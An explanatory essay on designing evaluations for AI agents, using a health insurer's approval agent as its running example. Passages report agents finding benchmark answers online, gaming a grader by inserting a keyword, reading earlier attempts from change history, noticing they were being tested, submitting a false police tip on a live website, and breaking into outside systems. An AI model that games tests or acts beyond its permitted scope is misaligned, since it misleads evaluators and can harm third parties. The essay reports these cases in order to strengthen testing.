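Pass rates do not reveal most of these errors. Researchers found many of them by reading traces, often after a language model had searched the traces first. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs, according to Hardy and colleagues. Kapoor's team used language models to search 1,634 of the traces, from three of the benchmarks, for behaviour such as taking shortcuts and breaking instructions, then checked a sample of the results by hand.

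The researchers found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, since agents often recover from errors. The researchers also found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had already paid for its runs and had to discard the results.

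Traces also show differences between failures that get the same score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent scores zero on web benchmarks whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details. They found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

Reading every trace closely takes too much work, so testers need to choose which to read first. Kirgis and colleagues began with τ-bench tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and with tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Unexpected success is also a warning. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents kept passing one type of attack, and traced this to a server that the agents could reach directly. The insurer should also read a random sample of ordinary passes, because a wrong pass on a routine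 request will not stand out in any table of results.

When testers find a suspicious behaviour, they need to check whether it affects the score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing explicit rules for identifying the behaviour, checking the resulting labels against human judgement on new traces, and then comparing how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs has not inflated the score. The trace must also be complete, because a reader who can't see the agent's instructions can't tell whether the agent broke them.

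One objection is that a model reading traces may be just as unreliable as the grader it is checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a trace is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right, but their own results show why the model still needs to be checked.

### Programs, models and people as graders

Programs are the cheapest graders and can inspect a database directly, but they check only what their programmers thought of. CVE-Bench's grader counted one kind of attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For tasks that change records, the checklist recommends that the grader accept every correct end state and also check that records that should stay the same have not changed. The insurer's grader should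 therefore accept an escalation wherever the policy allows one and fail a run that alters another patient's file.

A model can grade things that are hard to specify in a program, such as whether a letter explains a refusal, but it can also make elementary mistakes. The model grader in WebArena accepted an empty reply as correct when the answer key said "N/A". A model's verdicts also depend on the evidence it receives. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the traces, one of their two model judges detected 8 incorrect fail verdicts instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

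Experts are the best judges of borderline cases, but they are expensive and do not always agree. In Dong and colleagues' study, two groups of people gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104 runs they both judged, a set chosen to include the hard cases. The insurer could sensibly have a program check the claims system, a model check the letters, and nurses and physicians grade borderline cases and a sample of the rest.

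It must then check the model against those experts. Simple agreement can mislead, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one gives each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

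In their review of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the 50 tasks as faulty, then compared their list with the Amazon team's and with those of two models. Because they flagged exactly half the tasks, chance agreement is 50% in every comparison. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 36 tasks, or 72%, so its kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks missed | Sound tasks flagged | Kappa |
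|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 5 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 1 | 9 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 2 | 12 | 0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the researchers nearly as well as the other human team did, but it made different mistakes. It missed almost nothing and raised more false alarms than that team did, so it is useful for a first search if a person confirms what it finds. The comparison probably overstates how well both models did, because the researchers had the models' labels before they did their own manual check.

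To avoid that problem, the insurer should have two clinicians grade the same runs separately, without seeing the model's verdicts. If the clinicians often disagree, the success criterion is unclear, and the insurer must fix it before judging any grader. Once the clinicians have resolved their disagreements, the insurer can compare the model's verdicts with theirs on runs that nobody used to write the model's instructions.

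The insurer should calculate the grading model's accuracy separately for right and wrong decisions. Suppose the clinicians find 20 wrong decisions in 200 runs. A grader that passed every run would agree with them 90% of the time but miss all 20 wrong decisions. Now suppose that a better grader passes 98% of right decisions but also 30% of wrong ones. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, its pass rate would be 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 91.2%. This is close to the true rate only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If a new version of the agent were right only 80% of the time, the pass rate would be 84.4%, a fall of 6.8 points when the true rate had fallen by 10.

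An insurer that knows both of the grader's error rates can correct for them, but 20 wrong decisions are too few to measure how often the grader passes a wrong decision. If it passed 6 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The insurer can easily make more examples by adding errors to correct decisions, such as a wrong patient number or an invented reason, as Hua and colleagues did with their faulty scripts. It can then count how many the grader still passes.

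## Which cases should a representative suite contain, and in what proportions?

Besides reliable graders, the insurer's suite needs the right mix of cases. Software engineers addressed the same problem with the *operational profile*, a description of the kinds of case a system will meet and how often each occurs. John Musa, a former software manager at Bell Labs, set out the method in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 1993. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he describes a service that forwards telephone calls. Fax calls made up 17% of its operations, so the testers gave them 85 of their 500 test cases.

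### How to draw up a profile

The insurer must first decide what counts as one case. A request that a doctor sends, corrects and resends could be one case or two, and the choice affects every percentage that follows. The agent has to reach a decision on each treatment, so it makes sense to count everything about one treatment as one case.

Next, the insurer divides the cases into *strata*, groups of similar cases that it will sample and report separately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends dividing them by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, so that the cases in each group are about equally hard. In a high-stakes job, it also makes sense to separate cases by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the insurer chooses three strata: urgent requests, where a delay could injure the patient; incomplete requests, which are not urgent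 but have pages missing; and routine requests, which are all the rest.

The insurer also has to know how often features occur together. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, give the example of hospital records. If 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, a program that chose sex and pregnancy independently would make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men. A similar mistake in the insurer's suite would be harder to notice. Doctors in a hurry may leave out pages more often, so a suite that chose urgency and missing pages independently could contain too few urgent requests with missing pages.

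The insurer can estimate the shares from its own records, because its nurses have been deciding these requests for years. Musa observed that software teams often don't know how much usage data the business side of their company holds. The records may not show which requests were incomplete, but two nurses could read a random sample of 400 requests and assign each to a stratum. If 20 of the 400 are urgent, the estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

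The insurer should also watch the nurses work and ask them what makes a request difficult. They might mention something that no database field records, such as a clinic whose faxes are barely legible. Complaints and incident reports can reveal further strata, but they can't show what share of requests each stratum makes up. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that a count of failures gives a rate only if someone has also recorded how much the system was used. Thirty complaints about refusals of urgent requests would be alarming if there had been 100 urgent requests, but much less so if there had been 10,000.

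### What to do before any usage data exist

Even this insurer has no data on how doctors will behave once an agent answers their requests. Strigini and Littlewood note that logs of manual work can show which operations people will need, but not how they will use a new system to perform them. A doctor who gets a decision within a minute might stop checking forms and let the agent find what is missing, which would raise the share of incomplete requests.

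A company with an entirely new service has less evidence of how customers will use it. Musa suggests using data from a similar system or the business case, which usually has to estimate how much customers will use each function. Strigini and Littlewood add trials with a prototype, but warn that people will avoid a function if the prototype's version of it is clumsy. If none of these sources is available, Musa would accept reasonable estimates. Musa, who also sold courses in the method, argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none, and this seems right.

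Experts can probably list dangerous cases more reliably than they can guess percentages. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) offers six categories of risk as a starting point: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and adversarial misuse. The insurer would have to work out which requests could lead to each. For example, two patients with the same name could lead to a privacy failure, and a doctor's letter could contain a hidden instruction to approve. Zhou drew the categories from earlier research and experience with one clinical research product, so they may not cover every danger.

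Once the agent is in use, the insurer should record the real mix of requests and compare it with these estimates.

### Common cases and dangerous cases

Two common aims for a test suite, matching the frequency of real cases and covering the rare, dangerous ones, conflict if every task counts equally. A suite of 300 tasks that matched the insurer's mix would contain only 15 urgent requests. A suite full of dangerous requests would test them thoroughly, but its pass rate would be a poor estimate of how the agent performs in an ordinary week. For this reason, Strigini and Littlewood tell testers not to count hand-picked cases when estimating reliability.

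*Stratified sampling* serves both aims. The insurer draws tasks at random within each stratum, taking as many as it likes from the rare ones, and then weights each stratum's result by its real share:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here W_h is the share of real cases that belong to stratum h, and p̂_h is the agent's success rate on the tasks from that stratum. If the insurer tests more tasks from a stratum, p̂_h becomes more precise, but its weight is still W_h.

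Strigini and Littlewood give an example in which a program fails only in a stratum containing 1% of the cases, and there it fails on a tenth of them. A tester who runs 1,000 cases in their natural proportions will run 10 from this stratum and has a 35% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who runs 100 from the stratum instead has a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15. Weighting the stratum's results by 1% keeps these failures from dominating the total.

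Reweighting can also correct a suite that has become unbalanced by accident. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different styles, but the rewriting failed more often at some levels of difficulty than at others. The paper therefore sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and restored each group's original weight. The insurer would need the same correction if it had to discard many incomplete requests because nobody could establish the right decision. But if the discarded requests were harder than the other incomplete ones, reweighting would not make up for their loss.

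Some failures are rare even within a stratum, such as writing one routine approval in ten thousand to the wrong patient's file. Drawing more tasks from that stratum won't help much with these. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes generating more continuations from partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. This method works within a single response. An insurer that wanted to use it on an agent would also have to copy the state of the claims system at each branch.

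### Two agents with almost the same score

Suppose the insurer has tested two agents. Its nurses and physicians have judged how harmful a failure is in each stratum, counting a failed routine request as one unit of harm.

| Stratum | Share of requests | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds | Harm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 98% | 94% | 1 |
| Incomplete | 15% | 80% | 92% | 5 |
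| Urgent | 5% | 50% | 85% | 100 |

Agent A's weighted success rate is 0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 92.9%, and Agent B's is 93.3%. In 10,000 requests, A would fail on 710 and B on 675, and few managers would choose between the agents on that basis.

If the insurer averages the three strata equally, A scores 76.0% and B scores 90.3%. This counts urgent requests as a third of the work, although they are only a twentieth. It gives the same comparison as using the true shares and treating a failed urgent request as 16 times as bad as a failed routine one. The insurer should use the equal average only if it accepts that value judgement.

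It is better to state the harm openly. If c_h is the harm of a failure in stratum h, the expected harm per request is

$$\hat{H} = \sum_h W_h\,c_h\,(1-\hat{p}_h)$$

This comes to about 2.67 units for Agent A and 0.86 for Agent B. Nearly all the difference comes from urgent requests, on which A would fail 250 times in 10,000 requests and B 75 times.

People will reasonably dispute the figure of 100, but the choice of agent doesn't depend on it. With these shares, B does less harm as long as a failure on an incomplete or urgent request is at least as bad as one on a routine request. Giving each stratum only one harm weight is a more serious simplification, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a needless escalation. If the two agents fail in different ways, the insurer needs a separate weight for each kind of failure.

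### How to divide the tasks among the strata

For a fixed number of tasks of equal cost, the insurer gets the most precise estimate of expected harm by making the number in each stratum proportional to

$$W_h\,c_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Setting every c_h to 1 gives the best division for estimating average success. (Strigini and Littlewood's version of that rule mistakenly omits the square root.) To measure Agent A's average success, the insurer should make 57% of the tasks routine, 30% incomplete and 13% urgent. To measure its expected harm, the insurer should make 4% routine, 10% incomplete and 86% urgent.

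The rule depends on success rates that nobody knows before the test. Strigini and Littlewood warn that hunches about where software will fail are often wrong, and that a sample based on a wrong hunch can do more harm than good. They think severity is usually the only practical reason to oversample when software is highly reliable. The insurer can judge severity in advance, so it has good reason to oversample urgent requests.

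With 300 tasks, 100 from each stratum would be a sensible compromise. Compared with a proportional sample of 240, 45 and 15, this would reduce the standard error of Agent A's expected harm from 0.65 units to 0.25. However, the average would be less precise for some agents. For Agent B, the standard error of the weighted success rate would rise from 1.4 percentage points to 2.0. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates test items, also guarantees each stratum at least an equal share of the items, so that common cases do not dominate the suite. Predicting performance in a particular job from such a suite still requires reweighting the results to match that job's mix of cases.

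### A proposal for representative sampling

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling of this kind for agents in general. Testers would divide the situations an agent may meet into regions, using features such as task type, tools, social setting and severity of failure, and estimate how often each region occurs and how damaging failures there would be. They would then choose scenarios that cover many regions, include severe risks, combine several pressures and don't repeat each other. Qi and colleagues express this as a formula, but call it a design principle and don't say how much weight each goal should have.

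Weighting scenarios by their real frequencies gives an estimate of average performance in deployment. If testers raise the weights of dangerous scenarios, the result is a risk assessment and no longer estimates that average.

The experiments in the paper test much less than this. They ran 13 AI models on 100 artificial scenarios with simulated tools. At least 14 scenarios tested each of five properties, such as reliability and safety, and many were deliberately adversarial. Llama 3.1 70B passed all 26 reliability scenarios but only 3 of the 22 safety scenarios. Its average pass rate in real use could therefore be very high or very low, depending on how often people make requests like those in the safety scenarios, and the study has no data on that.

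Two defences, which marked tool results as untrusted and blocked risky actions until someone confirmed them, reduced severity-weighted failures in all 13 models, though only slightly in one. This result is evidence about the defences, not about how to sample cases. Qi and colleagues did not sample scenarios from deployment logs, which they describe as the next step, or check whether their weighted scores predict failures in use. Their results support reporting each stratum separately, but the sampling method is still only a proposal.

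### If the profile is wrong or changes

One objection is that nobody knows the true profile and that it will change anyway. Strigini and Littlewood concede that no method can definitively measure a profile's accuracy. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* used simulated programs to examine four models that estimate reliability as testers find and fix faults. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

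The weighted sum behaves more simply. Moving one percentage point of the requests from routine to urgent lowers Agent A's success rate by 0.48 points, whatever the mix was before. The insurer can recalculate both agents' results for any mix without running another test:

| Routine / incomplete / urgent | Success, A | Success, B | Harm, A | Harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 2.67 | 0.86 |
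| 84% / 15% / 1% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 50% / 45% / 5% | 87.5% | 92.7% | 2.96 | 0.96 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 5.21 | 1.62 |

The ranking by success is sensitive to the mix of requests. If incomplete requests stay at 15%, Agent A moves ahead as soon as urgent requests fall below 4.1%, which is within the 3% to 8% range from the nurses' sample. The ranking by harm is much less sensitive. Agent A could do less harm only if incomplete requests fell below about 6% and urgent ones below about 0.1%. The insurer can therefore choose B for doing less harm without knowing the exact mix.

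Even an insurer that doesn't know its mix of cases can tell that A's success rate will be between 50% and 98% and B's between 85% and 94%, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of its parts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a model's reliability depends on what each user asks of it. Two insurers could buy the same agent and have quite different failure rates.

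Some published rankings hardly change under different weights. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks, ranked Kimi K3 first under every weighting tested, though models in the middle changed places. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, varied the weights of its grading criteria rather than those of the kinds of case, and no model moved by more than one place. An agent that leads in every stratum will stay first whatever the mix. Neither of the insurer's agents leads in every stratum, so the insurer has to examine the weights.

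Changing the weights does not help if the cases within a stratum change. When a new cancer drug is released, urgent requests may become harder while remaining 5% of the total. The old success rate for urgent requests then no longer applies, and the insurer needs new urgent tasks.

The profile may also lack a stratum altogether, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *More Agents, More Reliable?* avoids this for strata that testers have thought of but not yet seen, by using a range for each share. If m of M logged cases belong to a stratum, its estimated share lies between

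$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where s is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the log, expressed as a number of cases. With s = 2, a kind of request that never appeared among the nurses' 400 would have an estimated share of between 0 and 0.5%. If an agent always failed on such requests and each failure cost 100 units, they could add up to 0.5 units to the expected harm per request, more than half of Agent B's present total. For dangers that nobody has thought of, the insurer can keep an extra stratum for requests that fit none of the others, and have a nurse read whatever falls into it.

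## How are the tasks and the test environment built and kept current?

Once the insurer has decided how many tasks to take from each stratum, someone has to write them. Many organisations that already use agents have never done this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. The researchers also surveyed people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output.

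These samples are small. With 31 answers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 86%, and the respondents probably overrepresent the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues offer the study as evidence of how teams work, not as an estimate of how common each practice is. They finished collecting data in November 2025, so some of these teams may have built test sets since.

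One of the 20 teams has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The team spent months collecting and labelling data, because regulated fields have little public data. Outside its tests, the team learns that the agent was wrong only after the error has caused a financial loss or delayed an approval.

Companies that sell AI products don't seem much better prepared. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 of them and found that 17 had little confidence that a new model version improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 7 had no explicit criteria for judging results.

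### Turning a company's work into tasks

AlphaEval is also a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, and an insurer can learn more from how it was built than from its scores. Its developers spent about a month with each company and began by watching the work. A clinical data company had asked for an agent to convert Word documents into a structured format. In meetings, the developers learned that the job also involved working out the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to fields on a form and checking the result for conflicts.

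The researchers and the company then agreed on which part of the work could stand alone as a task, and the company's experts supplied or checked the correct answers. The company put each task into a standard package containing the instruction, the input files, settings such as the time limit, and a grading program. Finally, the researchers ran agents on the tasks and revised the tasks with the company, usually three or four times.

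The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, a rival product. These scores include partial credit, so 64.41 doesn't mean customers would have accepted 64% of the work. Opus 4.6 also served as a grader on some tasks, which may have raised its scores.

In one hiring task, the agent had to choose 6 of 24 résumés, and the grader compared its choice with the company's real interview decisions. This measures how closely the agent matches the company's decisions, including any mistakes it made. If the insurer used its nurses' old decisions as an answer key, an agent would get credit for repeating a nurse's mistake and none for avoiding it. Old decisions are a good way to find cases, but clinicians should decide those cases afresh.

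### Building a single task

Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. These tasks quickly show whether an agent repeats known mistakes, but not how well it performs in an ordinary week. To estimate that, the insurer also has to draw cases at random from its request log, in the numbers it has set for each stratum.

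A set of tasks drawn from failures can also be one-sided. If every escalation task comes from a case where the agent should have escalated but didn't, the team may end up with an agent that escalates nearly everything. Anthropic faced this problem with web search, and its team wrote some tests where the model should search and others where it should answer from what it knows. The insurer could pair each request that needs a nurse with a similar one that doesn't.

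Next, the insurer restores each file to its state when the request arrived, without the old decision, the letter to the doctor or any appeal.

Removing personal data can change the task. For example, if the criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan, replacing each date at random makes it impossible to tell whether the patient qualifies. Staff can preserve the interval by moving all of one patient's dates by the same number of days. They also need to use the same invented name throughout the notes, the database and the letters, unless a mismatch made the original case difficult. Retyping a barely legible fax would make the task easier, so they should replace the details on the scanned page instead. A patient with a very rare disease may still be recognisable after these changes, and the insurer may have to invent a comparable case.

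Clinicians then write the acceptance criteria. According to Anthropic, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Lu and colleagues warn that removing all the ambiguity from a task also removes what makes real work difficult. The insurer can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the ambiguity in the request and removing it from the criterion. A request with a missing page should reach the agent as it reached the nurse, but the clinicians should decide in advance whether the right action is to ask for the page or to escalate. If they still disagree after discussion, the criterion can accept either action, so that the insurer doesn't have to discard a kind of request that doctors will keep sending.

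Each task also needs a reference solution, a worked answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. Whoever writes it should use only the agent's tools and permissions. If a nurse writing the solution phones a colleague for the plan number, for example, the solution doesn't show that the agent could find it.

The agent must also be able to find out everything the grader checks. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found that a task could require a script without specifying its location, while the tests checked for it in only one place.

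The last step is to make sure every run starts from the same state. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the record of earlier attempts in the project's change history. In a claims system, similar traces could survive in draft letters, audit logs or saved searches. Leftover files can also cause failures. If they fill the disk and 30 runs fail, the failures come from one fault in the environment, not from the agent. The reset should include the system clock. Otherwise, a patient whose cover "lapsed last month" when the task was written will appear by next spring to have been without cover for much longer.

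### Imitating the live system and the people who use it

The most realistic test environment is a separate copy of the claims system filled with fictional records. Even a good copy leaves out other staff editing the same file, the heavy load on busy days and the outside systems that the live system depends on. Lu and colleagues list this gap among the main difficulties of building tests from real work. The copy also goes out of date whenever the insurer updates the live system.

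Replacing a tool with a stub, a small program that returns prepared answers, takes less work. A stub for the coverage database might return "lapsed" whenever the agent looks up one fictional patient. The stub is fast and gives the same answer each time, but it works only for queries the tester expected. An agent that reasonably searches by date of birth could get an error that the real database would never produce. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that a stand-in should reproduce the effects of the tool's description as well as its results, since the agent reads the description when deciding what to do.

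Stubs also make it easy to inject faults, such as a timeout, a renamed field or a service that does not respond. Suppose the claims system records an approval but the confirmation never arrives. A careless agent might submit the approval again, and a tester could wait months for this fault to occur naturally. Huo and colleagues note that frameworks for building agents rarely support fault injection. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered non-functional requirements, such as security, speed and resilience. Because the tester decides how often each injected fault occurs, the insurer should report the results of fault tests separately from its estimate of ordinary performance.

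To test an agent that talks to people, testers usually have a second language model play the person. At the insurer, it could play a clerk in a doctor's office whom the agent asks for a missing page. Unless its instructions say otherwise, the simulated clerk may send the right page at once, whereas a real office might take four days or send another patient's notes. The insurer can use records of real exchanges to write such delays and errors into the instructions. The simulated clerk can also make mistakes that its instructions don't call for, such as denying that the page exists, so testers have to check whether the agent caused a failure.

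The agent may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's website, the company says it does not trust those results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. The scenarios included an attempted murder, so they were easier to recognise as tests than a request for a knee scan. But a patient named "Test Patient 14" could still give the insurer's test away, and realistic names are easy to use instead.

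### Why tests should not reach real systems

Giving the agent live access would solve many of these problems, but it creates a worse one, because the agent's mistakes can then have real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

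The testers had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Although Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

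Clear task instructions are worth writing, but they can't replace technical limits on what a model can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating each task's targets, permitted actions and network limits.

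The insurer therefore needs to block outside connections from the test network, issue passwords that do not work on the live system, and send all letters and faxes to a folder that only testers read. Before each round of tests, someone should try to reach the live claims system from inside the test environment, and cancel the round if they succeed. An agent that needs medical guidelines from the web can use saved copies. These will go out of date, but every version of the agent will see the same pages.

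### Keeping tasks out of prompts and training data

Engineers who improve an agent by studying its failures gradually fit it to the test. The usual remedy is to divide the tasks into a development set, which the engineers may read, and a held-out set, which they may not. All requests from one patient belong in the same set, because their files will share details.

The most direct kind of leak is a test task copied into the prompt, as happened with the τ-bench agent whose results Kapoor's team had to discard. But a held-out set can lose its value even if nobody copies anything. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 90%. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 94% or 95% on average, just by luck. The effect is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same tasks, but the winner's score will still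 usually overstate its true success rate. The team should choose the prompt on the development set and run only the winner on the held-out tasks. If engineers later need to read a held-out failure to fix it, they should move that task to the development set and add a new one to the held-out set.

Tasks can also leak into a model's training data. This is mainly a danger for public benchmarks, but it can happen to private tasks if the model's supplier trains on its customers' data. Pan and colleagues found teams whose contracts forbid this, including the one that prepares insurance requests. The insurer can also compare results on cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. A much lower score on the newer cases would be a warning sign of leakage, though those cases might simply be harder.

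### Replacing stale tasks and recording versions

As long as similar requests keep arriving, a representative suite should include tasks that every agent passes. If the insurer removed them, the agent's success rate would fall even though the agent hadn't changed.

Tasks become stale when the work changes. If the insurer drops its physiotherapy rule, every task that depends on the rule needs a new verdict. Standards can also shift, and several companies in AlphaEval raised theirs during the project as agents improved. The insurer could have clinicians review each task once a year, and immediately after any change to the criteria it tests. The insurer should also keep adding recent requests. It can move old tasks that are still correct but no longer typical to the regression set, which has different rules about change.

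The tasks, graders, stubs and simulated clerk's instructions all belong under version control, software that records who changed what and when. Each result should include the version of the suite that produced it. Suppose an agent scored 91% in March and its successor scored 94% in June, but the insurer corrected 12 of the 300 tasks in between. The corrections could explain the whole gain, since 12 tasks are worth 4 percentage points. To find out whether the agent improved, the insurer can run the old agent on the new suite or compare the two agents on the 288 unchanged tasks.

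Someone has to be responsible for building and maintaining the tasks and the test environment. At Anthropic, the most effective arrangement was for a dedicated team to run the infrastructure while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. For the insurer, this would mean giving nurses paid time to write and review tasks. A developer who tests the agent alongside other work is unlikely to notice that a refusal cites a rule the insurer has dropped.

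### Running only some of the tasks

A full suite can be expensive to run after every change. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, studied whether part of a suite would do. Using published results from ten agent benchmarks, they compared 14 ways of choosing tasks without running the agent first. Some methods aimed for variety and others looked for tasks that seemed difficult. These are typical results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark:

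| Tasks run | Cost | Error in success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | $225 | none | 136 |
| 100 at random | $45 | 3.3 points | 27 |
| 100 from varied categories | $47 | 1.8 points | 29 |
| 100 that an AI model rated hardest | $80 | 25.8 points | 53 |

For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, choosing tasks from varied categories gave an estimate within 0.8 points of the full result. Choosing the hardest tasks exposed nearly twice as many failures as a random sample, but still only 39% of the total. It also gave a badly distorted success rate, and the tasks cost more to run.

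Small suites gain much less. A random fifth of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks is only ten tasks, and the typical error was 10.8 points. Choosing tasks from varied categories raised the error to 13.0 points.

The category method also takes one task from each category in turn, however small the category is. It divided SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, 30 of which contained a single task. Those 30 tasks are 6% of the benchmark but 30% of the selected 100. This caused little error on SWE-bench Verified, but on a benchmark of competitive programming the method's typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Asgari and colleagues did not reweight the results, and their method took the longest tasks in each category first, so either choice could have contributed to the larger error. The insurer can avoid both problems by using stratified sampling.

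Running a fifth of the suite is enough for a quick check after a small wording change. The insurer should run the full suite before deciding whether to deploy a new version, because a subset that estimates average performance well may still omit the one urgent request that the new version wrongly refuses.

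## What should be measured besides the average success rate?

Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail in different ways, so the insurer needs other measures to tell them apart. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the insurer can plan around the second agent's failures more easily, as with the consistent and erratic agents in *χ-Bench*.

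### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

One such measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one of them. If there are T tasks and p_t is the agent's chance of success on task t, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k} \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

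| | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always, one never | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as a measure of whether an agent can succeed at a task when allowed retries, and pass^k as a measure of whether its success is reproducible. A programmer who can test several patches and keep one that works may reasonably care about pass@k. The insurer can't test several decisions this way, because the agent's first decision goes straight to the doctor.

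Retries could even harm the insurer. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain request each time the doctor submits it, and the doctor can resubmit it after each refusal. With eight attempts, the doctor has a 57% chance of getting a wrongful approval.

Testers don't know the true p_t, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate in *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents, is

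$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

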